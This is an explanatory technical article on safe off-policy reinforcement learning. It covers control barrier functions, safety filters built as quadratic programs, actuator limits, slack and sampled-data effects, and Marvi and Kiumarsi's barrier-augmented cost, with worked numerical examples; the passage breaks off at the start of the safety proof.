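# Safe off-policy reinforcement learning with control barrier functions

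## The task and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns to control a system by trial and error. It applies an action, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that yield more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also restricts the states the system may pass through. For example, a walking robot should not fall, and a car should not touch the car in front. One approach combines off-policy learning, from machine learning, with control barrier functions, from control theory. Off-policy learning lets a program improve its controller using stored data, including data from other controllers. A control barrier function converts the requirement that the system never leave a given set of states into an inequality that each action must satisfy.

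The task is to improve a policy (the rule that picks the actions) from stored data while keeping the system inside a safe set both during and after training. Most of the difficulty is in staying safe during training. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) observed in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* that reinforcement learning's success with physical systems had come mostly in simulation, where a learner can fail many times before it succeeds. On hardware, a poor early policy can break the machine or hurt someone.

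### Learning from stored experience

Researchers model the problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. Control engineers write x for the state and u for the action; machine-learning researchers write s and a for the same things. A policy may be random, in which case it assigns probabilities to the actions available in x. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards

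r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

The Q-function, Q(x, u), is the expected return after applying u in state x and following the policy from then on. It satisfies a recursion in which Q(x, u) equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected Q of the next state and next action. A learner can therefore correct its estimate of Q one transition at a time, where a transition is a record (x, u, r, x′) of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An actor-critic algorithm trains two neural networks on these records. The critic estimates Q using the recursion, and the actor, which is the policy, is adjusted towards actions with high estimated Q.

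In Sutton and Barto's definition, given in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an on-policy method evaluates or improves the policy that makes the decisions, while an off-policy method evaluates or improves a policy different from the one that generated the data. The policy that generated the data is the behaviour policy, and the one being evaluated or improved is the target policy. Off-policy learning is possible because a transition records what the system did when it received u in state x, no matter what chose u. The learner therefore keeps its transitions in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. On-policy algorithms have to discard most of their past data. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) points out that some of the most common on-policy algorithms need new samples for nearly every policy update.

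Their own algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), is off-policy, and it rewards the policy for randomness as well as for success. At each step it credits the actor with the ordinary reward plus a "temperature" times the entropy of the policy, entropy being a measure of how spread out the action probabilities are. Training alternates between two activities:

- The current actor draws an action, the system responds, and the transition goes into the buffer.
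- The algorithm draws a batch of old transitions and updates its networks. For each transition it computes a target for the critic: the stored reward plus γ times the critic's estimate at the stored next state, with an entropy bonus. The next action in that estimate is a fresh draw from the current actor, which is how old data can inform the value of a new policy. The actor then shifts towards high-Q actions at the stored states, and the temperature adjusts to hold the entropy near a chosen level.

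SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to be too optimistic.

Off-policy learning saves enough interaction to matter on real machines. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot to walk in 160,000 steps, about two hours of real time, with no simulation beforehand. A three-fingered robot hand learned to turn a valve in 3 hours when the algorithm received the valve's position directly; an earlier group had reported 7.4 hours for the same task with PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm. Haarnoja and colleagues also write that too many falls would eventually damage the walking robot, which they address by reducing the number of training steps. This reduces the number of falls but doesn't prevent any particular one, and a person still had to set the robot back on its feet.

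### The safe set and the barrier condition

Preventing a particular fall requires a definition of safety that applies to each state. The designer chooses a function h that assigns a number to every state. The safe set consists of the states where h(x) ≥ 0, and its boundary is where h(x) = 0. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety as forward invariance of the safe set, which means that a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

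The distance to the nearest obstacle is often the wrong choice for h, because a system can be clear of obstacles and still be unable to avoid a collision. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) separates the constraint set (all states that break no rule) from a safe set, a part of the constraint set in which some sequence of actions can keep the system indefinitely. Its running example is a small car that drives at up to 1.5 metres per second and can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second each second. If the car heads for a wall one metre away at top speed and cannot steer, it will crash, because it needs 1.5²/2 = 1.125 metres to stop. If d is the distance to the wall and v the speed, the function h = d − v²/2 is negative in this state and non-negative exactly where full braking can still stop the car in time.

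Wang and colleagues call a set control invariant if some choice of actions can keep the system inside it, and forward invariant under a given policy if that policy does keep the system inside. The braking set is control invariant, but a half-trained policy that accelerates towards the wall will still leave it. The barrier condition prevents this by restricting the policy's actions.

In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that, for a smooth h whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, the safe set is invariant if and only if h does not decrease at any boundary point. His theorem restricts the motion only on the boundary itself, and a controller needs its instructions earlier than that. Some later authors required that h never decrease anywhere. This is safe and much too strict, since a car under such a rule could never drive up to the wall at all. The modern definition, which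 Ames and colleagues set out, lies in between. A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h for which, at every safe state, some allowed action achieves

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set h may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks with h and reaches zero at the boundary, where the condition becomes Nagumo's.

For the car, dh/dt is −v(1 + u), where u is the acceleration. Taking α(h) = h gives the rule v(1 + u) ≤ h. At 1 metre per second and two metres from the wall, h is 1.5 and the car may still accelerate at up to 0.5 metres per second squared. At the same speed but 0.75 metres from the wall, h is 0.25 and the car must brake at 0.75 metres per second squared or harder. On the boundary, where h is 0, the car must brake fully. Full braking satisfies the rule in every safe state, so h is a valid CBF.

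Ames and colleagues report two theorems about the condition. If the gradient of a CBF does not vanish on the boundary of the safe set, any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the inequality keeps the set forward invariant. Conversely, if some controller can keep a closed and bounded set of this kind invariant, the function h that defines the set is a CBF on it.

Reinforcement learning proceeds in steps, and the discrete-time version of the condition suits it better. A function h is a discrete-time CBF if, for every safe state, some allowed action leads to a next state with

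h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η)h(xₜ)

where η lies between 0 and 1. The proof of invariance takes one line. If h(x₀) ≥ 0 and every executed action meets the condition, then h(xₜ) ≥ (1 − η)h(xₜ₋₁) ≥ … ≥ (1 − η)ᵗh(x₀) ≥ 0 for every t.

The number η is the largest fraction of the remaining margin that one step may use up. Starting from h = 1, a system with η = 0.1 still has a margin of at least about 0.35 after ten steps, whereas η = 0.5 guarantees only about 0.001. At η = 0 the margin may never shrink. At η = 1 the condition requires only that the next state be safe, so the system may brake at the last possible moment. A smaller η is more cautious but may require stronger actuators. A function that qualifies as a CBF at one η also qualifies at any larger η up to 1, but one that qualifies at 0.5 may fail at 0.05 because no allowed action is strong enough.

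Noise or an error in the model can also put a system outside the safe set, where h(x₀) is negative. If the actions can meet the condition there too, with η above zero, the same chain of inequalities still holds. The lower bound (1 − η)ᵗh(x₀) then rises towards zero, and the state converges to the safe set. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) contains the proof.

The invariance proof requires knowing, before applying u, whether the next state will meet the condition. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, note that the discrete-time condition suits reinforcement learning because a program can evaluate it directly on a sampled transition, without computing derivatives. (They define the safe set by h ≤ 0, so their inequalities point the other way.) Any replay buffer can therefore serve as a record of which past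 transitions met the condition and which did not. But checking x′ after the transition can't prevent a violation. Preventing one requires predicting x′ with a model of the system or a learned substitute for one.

### Limits on expected cost

Much of the earlier work on safe reinforcement learning asked for something weaker. A constrained Markov decision process, as *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines it, adds one or more cost functions to the ordinary process and puts a limit d on the expected discounted total of each:

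E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

If entering an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and d = 0.01, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred satisfies the constraint. Discounting weakens the constraint further because late accidents barely count. At γ = 0.99, entering an unsafe state at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total cost. Limiting an average is appropriate for some costs, such as fuel or wear. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where it isn't: a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface, and one mistake is irreversible.

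The two kinds of constraint can be equivalent in theory. *FISAR* (2020) includes a construction in which every violating step has a cost of 1, costs are not discounted, the horizon is finite and the limit on the expected total cost is zero. A policy can then meet the limit only if its probability of a violation is zero. But a typical algorithm for constrained processes estimates costs from experience and adjusts the policy until the estimate is within the limit, so with a limit of zero it would have to learn from the violations it must avoid. Cheng and colleagues make the general point that a learner without a model has to discover what is safe through interaction and may violate safety in its early attempts.

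Other formulations lie between these two. A chance constraint requires the system to stay safe with at least a stated probability. A constraint on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) limits the average over the worst cases rather than over all cases.

### Safe data and a safe policy

Off-policy learning can still be dangerous, because the target policy can improve without acting but a behaviour policy usually has to act to collect the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that off-policy algorithms often keep collecting data as they learn, and that only offline reinforcement learning works from a fixed dataset with no further interaction. SAC collects data as it learns. Its behaviour policy is the current actor, its buffer holds data collected by earlier actors, and its entropy bonus encourages all of them to try a wide range of actions. Nothing in the update of the target policy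 restrains the behaviour policy at the moment it acts, so the behaviour policy needs its own protection.

Offline training removes the risk of new exploration, but whoever collected the dataset already took that risk, and the final policy must still be shown to be safe on the real system. A method can make data collection safe without making the final policy safe, or the reverse. Zhao and colleagues base their survey on this distinction. Methods that aim for safety after convergence typically use soft penalties, which allow free exploration and efficient learning, but the intermediate policies may be unsafe. Methods that aim for safety during training often use a CBF to bring each policy back into a set of safe policies. These methods need much more prior knowledge of the environment and explore less of it.

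A barrier that corrects every action during training can leave an actor that still proposes unsafe actions. If an engineer then removes the correction at deployment, nothing prevents the system from carrying out those actions.

Experts can also disagree about what a given method achieves. Cheng and colleagues combine a CBF with DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm older than SAC, and claim safety with high probability throughout learning. Zhao and colleagues list the same method among those that are safe only after convergence, and stress that its guarantee depends on known dynamics of a restricted form and a well-calibrated estimate of the remaining dynamics.

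Kushwaha and Biron organise their review by where a barrier enters the learning loop, and four such places matter most for off-policy learning. The first is the cost function, which gains a term that grows as the state nears the boundary, so ordinary optimisation steers away from it. The second is a filter between the policy and the system. The actor proposes a nominal action, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem, usually a quadratic program, to find the nearest action that meets the barrier condition. The system receives this executed action instead. The third is the actor's loss, where a penalty for breaking the barrier condition trains the actor to propose safe actions unaided. The fourth is a learned critic, which estimates the barrier itself from stored transitions, much as a standard critic estimates Q. This helps when nobody can write down a suitable h by hand.

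## Writing the constraint as a barrier and building the safety filter

The filter is the most direct of the four uses of a barrier, and the other three use the same inequality. To build a filter, an engineer chooses a barrier function h and derives from it an inequality that the action must satisfy. The filter then solves for the action to execute at each step.

### From h to an inequality on the action

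The usual starting point is a control-affine system,

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f is the motion that happens without any action and g describes what the action adds. The state may enter f and g in complicated ways, but u enters only linearly. Many robots and vehicles fit this form when u stands for forces or torques.

By the chain rule, dh/dt is ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u, where ∇h is the gradient of h. If a is the vector that multiplies u, the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)) becomes

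a·u ≥ b, with b = −∇h(x)·f(x) − α(h(x))

In any one state a and b are fixed, so the allowed actions are those on one side of a flat boundary. The filter then solves

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² subject to a·u ≥ b

where u_nom is the nominal action. This is a quadratic program (QP), a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Ames and colleagues point out that with a single constraint and no limits on the action, the QP has a closed-form solution:

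u = u_nom + λa, where λ = max(0, (b − a·u_nom)/‖a‖²)

The number λ is the constraint's multiplier. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that λ is zero when the nominal action strictly satisfies the condition, and the filter then leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise the filter moves the action along a, the direction that raises dh/dt fastest, just far enough to satisfy the condition.

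### A point approaching a wall

Suppose a point moves along a line by x′ = x + 0.1u, and there is a wall at x = 1. Take h = 1 − x and η = 0.2. The discrete-time condition h(x′) ≥ (1 − η)h(x) becomes

1 − x − 0.1u ≥ 0.8(1 − x)

which simplifies to u ≤ 2(1 − x). At x = 0.8 the largest allowed action is 0.4. If the policy proposes 1.0, the filter executes 0.4 and the point moves to 0.84. The closed form gives the same answer. Here a = −0.1 and b = −0.04, so λ = (−0.04 + 0.1)/0.01 = 6 and u = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

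A policy that starts at 0.8 and proposes an action of 1.0 at every step would cross the wall on the third step without the filter. With it, the distance to the wall shrinks by a fifth each step (0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on) and never reaches zero. The filter doesn't change actions that move away from the wall.

For other values of η the bound is u ≤ 10η(1 − x):

| η | Largest allowed action at x = 0.8 | Executed action if the policy proposes 1.0 | Position beyond which the filter cuts a proposal of 1.0 |
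|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

All four filters keep the point out of the wall when the model is exact. The value of η determines how early they intervene, and so how much of the policy's behaviour reaches the system and the replay buffer.

### When the discrete-time filter stays a quadratic program

The wall example is a QP because h is affine in the state (linear plus a constant) and the next state is affine in the action. The discrete-time condition evaluates h at the next state, so u ends up inside h. With x′ = f(x) + g(x)u and h(x) = p·x + q, the condition reads

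p·g(x)u ≥ (1 − η)h(x) − q − p·f(x)

which is linear in u. If h is curved, or if the action enters the dynamics nonlinearly, this linearity generally disappears. In continuous time the chain rule takes u out of h, so the constraint is linear in u whatever the shape of the safe set, a contrast drawn by Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2026), in *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets*.

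Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended CBFs to discrete time and found that the filter becomes a nonlinear program in general. It is still manageable in some cases. For example, if the dynamics are affine in the action and h is concave, the allowed actions form a convex set (Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2025, *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions*). Staying inside a disc is one such constraint.

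The requirement to stay outside a disc can make the set of allowed actions non-convex. Let a point in the plane move by x′ = x + 0.1u, with an obstacle of radius 1 at the origin and h = ‖x‖² − 1. At x = (−1.5, 0), h is 1.25, so with η = 0.2 the next state must have h of at least 1. The actions (5, 10) and (5, −10) both achieve this, by passing above or below the obstacle. Their average, (5, 0), does not, because it moves the point to the obstacle's edge, where h is 0. The allowed set is therefore not convex, and the filter has to solve a harder optimisation problem. Paredes Salazar and colleagues explain that a global solver takes a long time, while a local solver can return an action that violates the constraint.

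Usevitch and colleagues restore convexity by replacing the obstacle with a flat boundary at each step. The filter draws this line through the obstacle point nearest to the current state, perpendicular to the direction of approach. In the example the line is x₁ = −1, and the affine barrier −1 − x₁ gives u₁ ≤ 1 (ignoring the small buffer they add). The resulting problem is easy to solve, but the constraint excludes both swerving actions above. *Real-Time Safe Bipedal Robot Navigation using Linear Discrete Control Barrier Functions* (2024) also uses affine barriers around convex obstacles to turn a walking robot's planning problem back into a QP.

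A flat boundary can also cause deadlock. If the policy keeps outputting (5, 0), the filter shortens the action but never changes its direction, so the point slowly approaches the obstacle and stays there. In their review, Kushwaha and Biron list deadlock and infeasibility among the open problems of filters with hard barrier constraints.

Other researchers change the model or the solver:

- Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, describe the state by a longer list of functions of it, chosen so that a linear model predicts their next values approximately. The list includes the original coordinates, so a limit on position remains affine.
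- Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give up the QP. Their controller samples whole sequences of actions, predicts where each leads, and discards those that break the barrier condition.
- Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use the continuous-time condition. They object that affine barriers can describe only obstacles with flat faces.

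### Actions that work through acceleration

In the wall example, the action directly affects the point's velocity. A car's pedals change its acceleration, which changes its speed and then its position. If d is the car's distance to the wall, v is its speed toward the wall and h = d, then dh/dt = −v, which does not contain the action u. The vector a is therefore zero, so the closed form divides by zero and the condition holds or fails regardless of what the policy does. The relative degree of h is the number of times h must be differentiated before u appears, which is one for the point and two for the car.

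The function d − v²/2 avoids the problem because it includes the speed, so that its first derivative contains u whenever the car is moving. A more mechanical remedy is a high-order CBF, which applies the barrier idea twice. Ames and colleagues describe a version called the exponential CBF. For the car, define

ν = dh/dt + p₁h = p₁d − v

and require dν/dt ≥ −p₂ν, where p₁ and p₂ are positive numbers. Keeping ν non-negative keeps h non-negative. Since dν/dt = −p₁v − u, the new condition contains the action:

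u ≤ p₁p₂d − (p₁ + p₂)v

With p₁ = p₂ = 2, this is u ≤ 4d − 4v. At d = 0.2 and v = 0.3, the car must brake at 0.4 or harder.

The guarantee now also requires ν to be non-negative at the start, which limits the speed to 0.4 at d = 0.2. If a car arrives there at speed 1, p₁ must be at least 5, and the condition then requires a deceleration of 5, twice the constant 2.5 that would be enough to stop it in time.

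Relative degree also causes trouble in learning experiments. Kushwaha and Biron's filter prevented all violations on a simulated cart-pole but had mixed results on simulated running and walking robots. Kushwaha and Biron attribute the mixed results partly to velocity barriers whose relative degree did not match how the actions affect the robots.

### Actuator limits

The high-order condition doesn't account for how hard the car can brake. Suppose the braking limit is 1, as for the small car in the earlier example, and the car is 1.5 metres from the wall at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second. With p₁ = p₂ = 2 the bound is u ≤ 0, so the car may hold its speed. If it then brakes only as much as the condition requires, the required braking exceeds 1 after about 0.31 seconds, and no available action satisfies the condition. Full braking would still stop the car in 0.85 metres, with 1.06 metres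 left before the wall, but it violates the barrier condition.

In *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) give an exact test for whether an allowed action exists when there is a single barrier and each actuator has a minimum and maximum. Setting each actuator to whichever limit contributes more to a·u gives the largest possible total, M. An allowed action exists if and only if b ≤ M. They also warn that passing the test in one state does not guarantee that the system will pass it later, as the car shows.

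To ensure that the actuators can always satisfy the CBF condition, an engineer can build h from a manoeuvre they can perform. Ames and colleagues choose a backup controller, such as full braking, and define h(x) as the smallest distance to danger that the system would reach if the backup took over in state x. Under mild conditions this h is a CBF, and the backup action satisfies its condition everywhere in the safe set. For the car, this method gives d − v²/2. For complicated systems, the engineer may have to find h by simulation and approximate its gradient numerically, which becomes computationally demanding as the number of state variables grows.

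Solving the problem without actuator limits and then clipping the result can violate the safety condition, even when an allowed action exists. Suppose two actuators must satisfy u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1.5, neither can exceed 1, and the policy proposes (0.6, 0). The closed form gives (1.05, 0.45). Clipping the first entry to 1 leaves a total of 1.45, which is too low. The correct answer is (1, 0.5). Autenrieb and colleagues find it by holding each actuator that hits its limit at that limit and sharing the remaining correction among the rest. If the proposed action is within the limits, this takes at most n passes for n actuators. The same method handles limits on how fast an actuator may move.

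Their method also distinguishes two failures that can look the same when using a general QP solver. The solver may stop without an answer because of a numerical problem or because no allowed action exists. A better solver helps with the first failure, but the second requires a prepared emergency response, and the action that attains M is a natural candidate.

### Slack

Many learning systems avoid an unsolvable QP by adding slack. The filter chooses a number ξ ≥ 0 along with the action, requires only

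h(x′) ≥ (1 − η)h(x) − ξ

and pays a penalty wξ² in the objective. If the action limits are consistent, this problem always has a solution. But the invariance proof needs the original condition at every step. When ξ is positive, the filter has established only the weaker bound, which may be below zero. The next state may still turn out to be safe, but the certificate does not cover that step. Kushwaha and Biron accordingly treat slack as a diagnosis of infeasibility and not as a certificate.

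With a squared penalty, the filter uses slack even when it doesn't need to. In the wall example at x = 0.8, with a proposal of 1.0 and w = 100, the filter chooses u = 0.6 with ξ = 0.02, although u = 0.4 would have needed no slack. If the policy keeps proposing 1.0, the point crosses the wall on the fifth step. Raising w to 10,000 reduces the eventual overshoot from 0.25 to 0.0025. With a penalty proportional to ξ and a weight above 10, the filter uses no slack at any safe position in this example. An engineer can also run the feasibility test first and allow slack only when the test fails.

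Emam and colleagues give their squared slack a large weight and justify the slack by cases in which no action satisfies the barrier condition and a violation is inevitable. The braking car shows that a violation can be avoidable even when no action satisfies the barrier condition. Ames and colleagues put slack only on their controller's stability condition, which drives the system towards its goal. When this condition conflicts with the barrier condition, the system makes less progress towards its goal but the controller still enforces the barrier condition.

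### Several constraints at once

A system with several barriers must usually satisfy all of them, and each adds one inequality. If the point also has a wall at 0, with h₂ = x, then at x = 0.8 the allowed actions run from −1.6 to 0.4. The problem is still a QP, but the one-line formula no longer applies. Ames and colleagues describe a walking robot that must land its foot on stepping stones. Its controller keeps the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, which forces the foot onto the stone at the end of the step. Both barriers constrain the foot's position, so both have relative degree two.

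Two valid CBFs can still conflict. For example, a car with a wall ahead and a fast vehicle behind may need to brake to satisfy one barrier and accelerate to satisfy the other. Because conditions that can each be satisfied alone may be impossible to satisfy together, checking the barriers separately does not guarantee that the filter always has a solution. Slack can also obscure which barrier failed. Emam and colleagues use one slack variable for all the barriers, so a positive value relaxes every constraint at once.

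Some requirements are met when at least one of several inequalities holds. For example, a point avoids a square obstacle if it is to the left of it, to the right, above or below. Such a requirement makes the set of allowed actions non-convex. The filter of Paredes Salazar and colleagues makes the problem convex again by enforcing only the inequality with the largest margin in the current state. The safe set remains invariant even when the selected inequality changes from step to step. While the selection stays the same, the point must stay on one side of the obstacle.

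### Between sampling instants

A digital controller measures the state, computes an action and holds it until the next measurement, which is called a zero-order hold. The continuous-time condition assumes that the action adjusts continuously, so a filter that checks the condition only at measurements can fail. In the wall example, if the point moves by dx/dt = u and α(h) = ch, the condition is u ≤ c(1 − x). Holding the largest allowed action for 0.1 seconds multiplies the margin by 1 − 0.1c. At c = 2 this factor is 0.8, which matches η = 0.2. At c = 15 a point at x = 0.8 may move at speed 3, so it can reach 1.1, past the wall at x = 1, before the next measurement.

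The discrete-time condition prevents that, but it constrains the state only at the measurement times. In the disc example, an action of (30, 0) takes the point from (−1.5, 0) to (1.5, 0). Since h is 1.25 at both ends, the condition holds even though the point passes through the middle of the obstacle.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, close the gap with a margin. Rewritten for a safe set with h ≥ 0, one of their conditions is

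dh/dt ≥ −(η/T)h + ½TK

where T is the time between measurements and K bounds how fast dh/dt can fall within one interval. If the condition holds at each measurement, the system is safe at all times in between. It is linear in the action, so the filter remains a QP. They prove that its margin is at most half that of a comparable condition derived from continuous time. In the wall example h changes at a constant rate between measurements, so K is zero and the bound is again u ≤ 2(1 − x).

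For the car with h = d − v²/2 and accelerations between −1 and 1, K is 2. With T = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the condition is v(1 + u) ≤ 2h − 0.1, which no action satisfies when h is below 0.05. The margin therefore makes the outer strip of the safe set unusable. Breeden and colleagues call the strip's width the physical margin, and it shrinks as T decreases. Model errors require a further margin.

Delays between computing an action and applying it cause a similar problem. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) derives conditions for sampled systems with delay and demonstrates them on a simulated Segway. These conditions are also linear in the action. If the computer is fast enough, the filter can also run more often than the policy. Emam and colleagues suggest holding the policy's proposed action fixed and re-solving the QP at shorter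 intervals, so that a slow policy doesn't limit how often the safety check runs.

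## Putting the barrier in the cost and learning off-policy in continuous time

A cost that includes the barrier makes the optimisation account for the boundary along the whole trajectory, whereas the policy behind a safety filter doesn't plan for it. *Safe reinforcement learning* (Marvi and Kiumarsi, 2021) combines such a cost with an off-policy algorithm. It followed their 2020 conference paper, *Safe Off-policy Reinforcement Learning Using Barrier Functions*. Marvi's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Control Design for Uncertain Systems* (2021), reprints the article with its proofs.

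### The augmented cost

Control engineers usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. For a control-affine system dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, Marvi and Kiumarsi minimise

∫ (Q(x) + uᵀRu + B(x)) dt

from the present to infinity, without discounting. Q(x) is positive everywhere except at the target state, which is the origin. The matrix R sets the price of control effort; with a single action it is just a positive number. B(x) is the barrier cost, which is positive inside the safe set and infinite on its boundary. It is therefore large where h is small.

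Marvi uses the barrier cost

B(x) = log((κh(x) + 1)/(κh(x)))

where κ is a damping coefficient. With base-10 logarithms and κ = 5, B is 0.08 at h = 1, 0.48 at h = 0.1 and 1.3 at h = 0.01. A larger κ confines the effect to a thinner strip along the boundary, and a smaller κ gives a more cautious controller. No inequality restricts the individual action. Marvi's argument is that B dominates the cost near the boundary, so the optimal action will reduce it.

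Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin (2023) also build barriers of this kind into an optimal control problem. They apply Q-learning to linear systems whose dynamics are partly unknown.

### Evaluating one policy on another's trajectories

Let V(x) be the total cost of following a target policy uᵢ from state x. If the system followed uᵢ, V would fall at exactly the rate at which the policy incurs cost. Writing L for Q + B, this means

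∇V·(f + guᵢ) = −L − uᵢᵀRuᵢ

But the system actually receives the behaviour policy's action u. Along its trajectory,

dV/dt = ∇V·(f + gu) = −L − uᵢᵀRuᵢ + ∇V·g(u − uᵢ)

The last term still contains g. Policy improvement removes it. The improved action minimises uᵀRu + ∇V·gu, the part of the cost and of the change in V that depends on the action, and the minimum is at

u_next = −½R⁻¹gᵀ∇V

so gᵀ∇V equals −2R u_next. Substituting this and integrating over an interval of length T gives the off-policy integral Bellman equation:

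V(x(t)) − V(x(t − T)) = −∫ (L + uᵢᵀRuᵢ) dτ − 2∫ u_nextᵀR(u − uᵢ) dτ

Neither f nor g appears in the equation. It is exact for any T. The recorded trajectory supplies x and u, the designer knows L and R, and the unknowns are V and u_next. Methods that replace the derivative of V with a difference over an interval are called integral reinforcement learning. Marvi credits the version for linear systems with unknown dynamics to Yu Jiang and Zhong-Ping Jiang, who published it in 2012.

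A small example shows how it works. Take dx/dt = u with cost x² + u² and no barrier, and let the target policy be −2x. Suppose V = px² and u_next = −qx, with p and q unknown. Before integration, the equation reads

2pxu = −5x² + 2qx(u + 2x)

Matching the terms in x² gives q = 1.25, and matching the terms in xu gives p = q. The improved policy is therefore −1.25x. Repeating the calculation gives −1.025x and then −1.0003x, approaching the optimal policy −x. Every step can use the same recorded trajectory.

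However, the trajectory must vary enough to determine both p and q. If the behaviour policy is also −2x, then u − uᵢ is always zero and q drops out of the equation. If the behaviour policy is −3x without noise, the equation reduces to 6p = 5 + 2q, and more data only give the same equation. The behaviour policy therefore needs added noise so that u varies independently of x, a requirement control theorists call excitation.

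### Policy iteration by least squares

In general V and u_next aren't simple multiples of known functions. Marvi represents V as a weighted sum of critic features and u_next as a weighted sum of actor features. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Apply a stabilising and safe behaviour policy with added noise, and record the states and actions over N intervals.
2. Choose a first target policy that is also stabilising and safe.
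3. Compute the integrals on each interval for the current target policy. Each interval gives one linear equation in the unknown weights.
4. Solve the N equations by least squares to get V and u_next.
5. Make u_next the new target policy and return to step 3 with the same data, until the weights settle.
6. Apply the final policy to the system.

The least-squares problem has a unique solution only if there are as many independent equations as weights. Marvi requires more intervals than weights, as well as samples close to the safety boundary, because B is almost flat elsewhere. The second requirement conflicts with safety because, before the algorithm has learned anything, the behaviour policy has to bring a noisy system towards the boundary without crossing it.

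According to Marvi, the designer can use whatever is known about the dynamics to build a conservative behaviour policy. The method therefore needs a model to start safely, although the learning step is model-free.

The first target policy also matters, even though it is never applied to the system. Suppose it is +x in the example above. This policy drives the state away from the origin, so its true cost is infinite. The equation still has the solution p = q = −1, which assigns the policy a negative cost and gives +x again as the improved policy. A least-squares solver would report no error.

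### The lane-keeping test

Marvi tests the method on a simulated car travelling at 27.7 metres per second. The state consists of the lateral displacement from the lane centre, the lateral velocity, the heading error and its rate of change, and the action is the steering angle. The car must stay within 0.45 metres of the lane centre on either side. Each limit has its own barrier, with damping coefficients of 0.95 and 2.

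The weights settled after six iterations. Marvi reports that after learning the car stayed within its limits and the other states converged to zero.

The test provides little evidence about how a barrier shapes a policy near the boundary. The actor's features were the four state variables, so the learned policy was a linear feedback with fixed gains. The barrier could change those gains, but it couldn't make the steering correction grow disproportionately as the car approached the edge of its lane. The critic's features were polynomials, which stay finite at the edge. Marvi's safety theorem concerns exact value functions, so it doesn't automatically apply to a controller fitted with these features.

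### How much the barrier changes the optimal policy

Marvi and Kiumarsi claim that adding the barrier to the cost does not affect the controller's optimality within what they call the safe region. In the dissertation, this region is the part of the safe set where the barrier cost is no larger than the state cost Q.

A case with an exact solution can test the claim. Take dx/dt = u, a wall at x = 1, and the cost

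x² + u² + 0.01x²/(1 − x)²

At the optimum, the policy equals its own improvement, so ∇V = −2u. Substituting this in the equation for V gives u² = L, and hence

u = −x√(1 + 0.01/(1 − x)²)

Without the barrier, the optimal action is −x. The barrier changes this action negligibly at x = 0.5, from −0.5 to about −0.51, but at x = 0.9 it changes the action from −0.9 to about −1.27. The point x = 0.9 is still in the safe region, since the barrier cost and the state cost are both 0.81 there.

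A smaller barrier weight moves this discrepancy but does not remove it. With a weight of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the action at x = 0.9 is −0.904, but the region now extends to x = 0.99, where the barrier again doubles the state cost and makes the action √2 times as strong.

So the claim is only approximately true, and the approximation improves with distance from the wall. Starting from x = 0.9, however, the policy with the barrier raises the original cost, the integral of x² + u², by only about half a percent. Marvi also proves a weaker result, that a large enough κ makes the barrier cost at any given interior state as small as desired.

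A different problem with the logarithmic barrier is that B is positive at the origin, where Q is zero. The origin therefore fails the test for belonging to the safe region, although Marvi's definition requires the region to contain it. In the lane-keeping test, the two barriers add about 0.85 to the cost at the lane centre (with base-10 logarithms), whereas the displacement cost at the lane's edge is about 0.41. Because the cost accumulates forever without discounting, any policy that settles at the origin has an infinite total cost. The barrier x²/(1 − x)² avoids this because it is zero at the origin.

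### From finite cost to safety

Marvi's safety proof starts from a safe policy with finite total cost. Each improvement step never raises the total cost, so every later policy also has finite cost. Marvi concludes that B stays bounded along the trajectory, and that the system therefore never reaches the boundary, where B is infinite.

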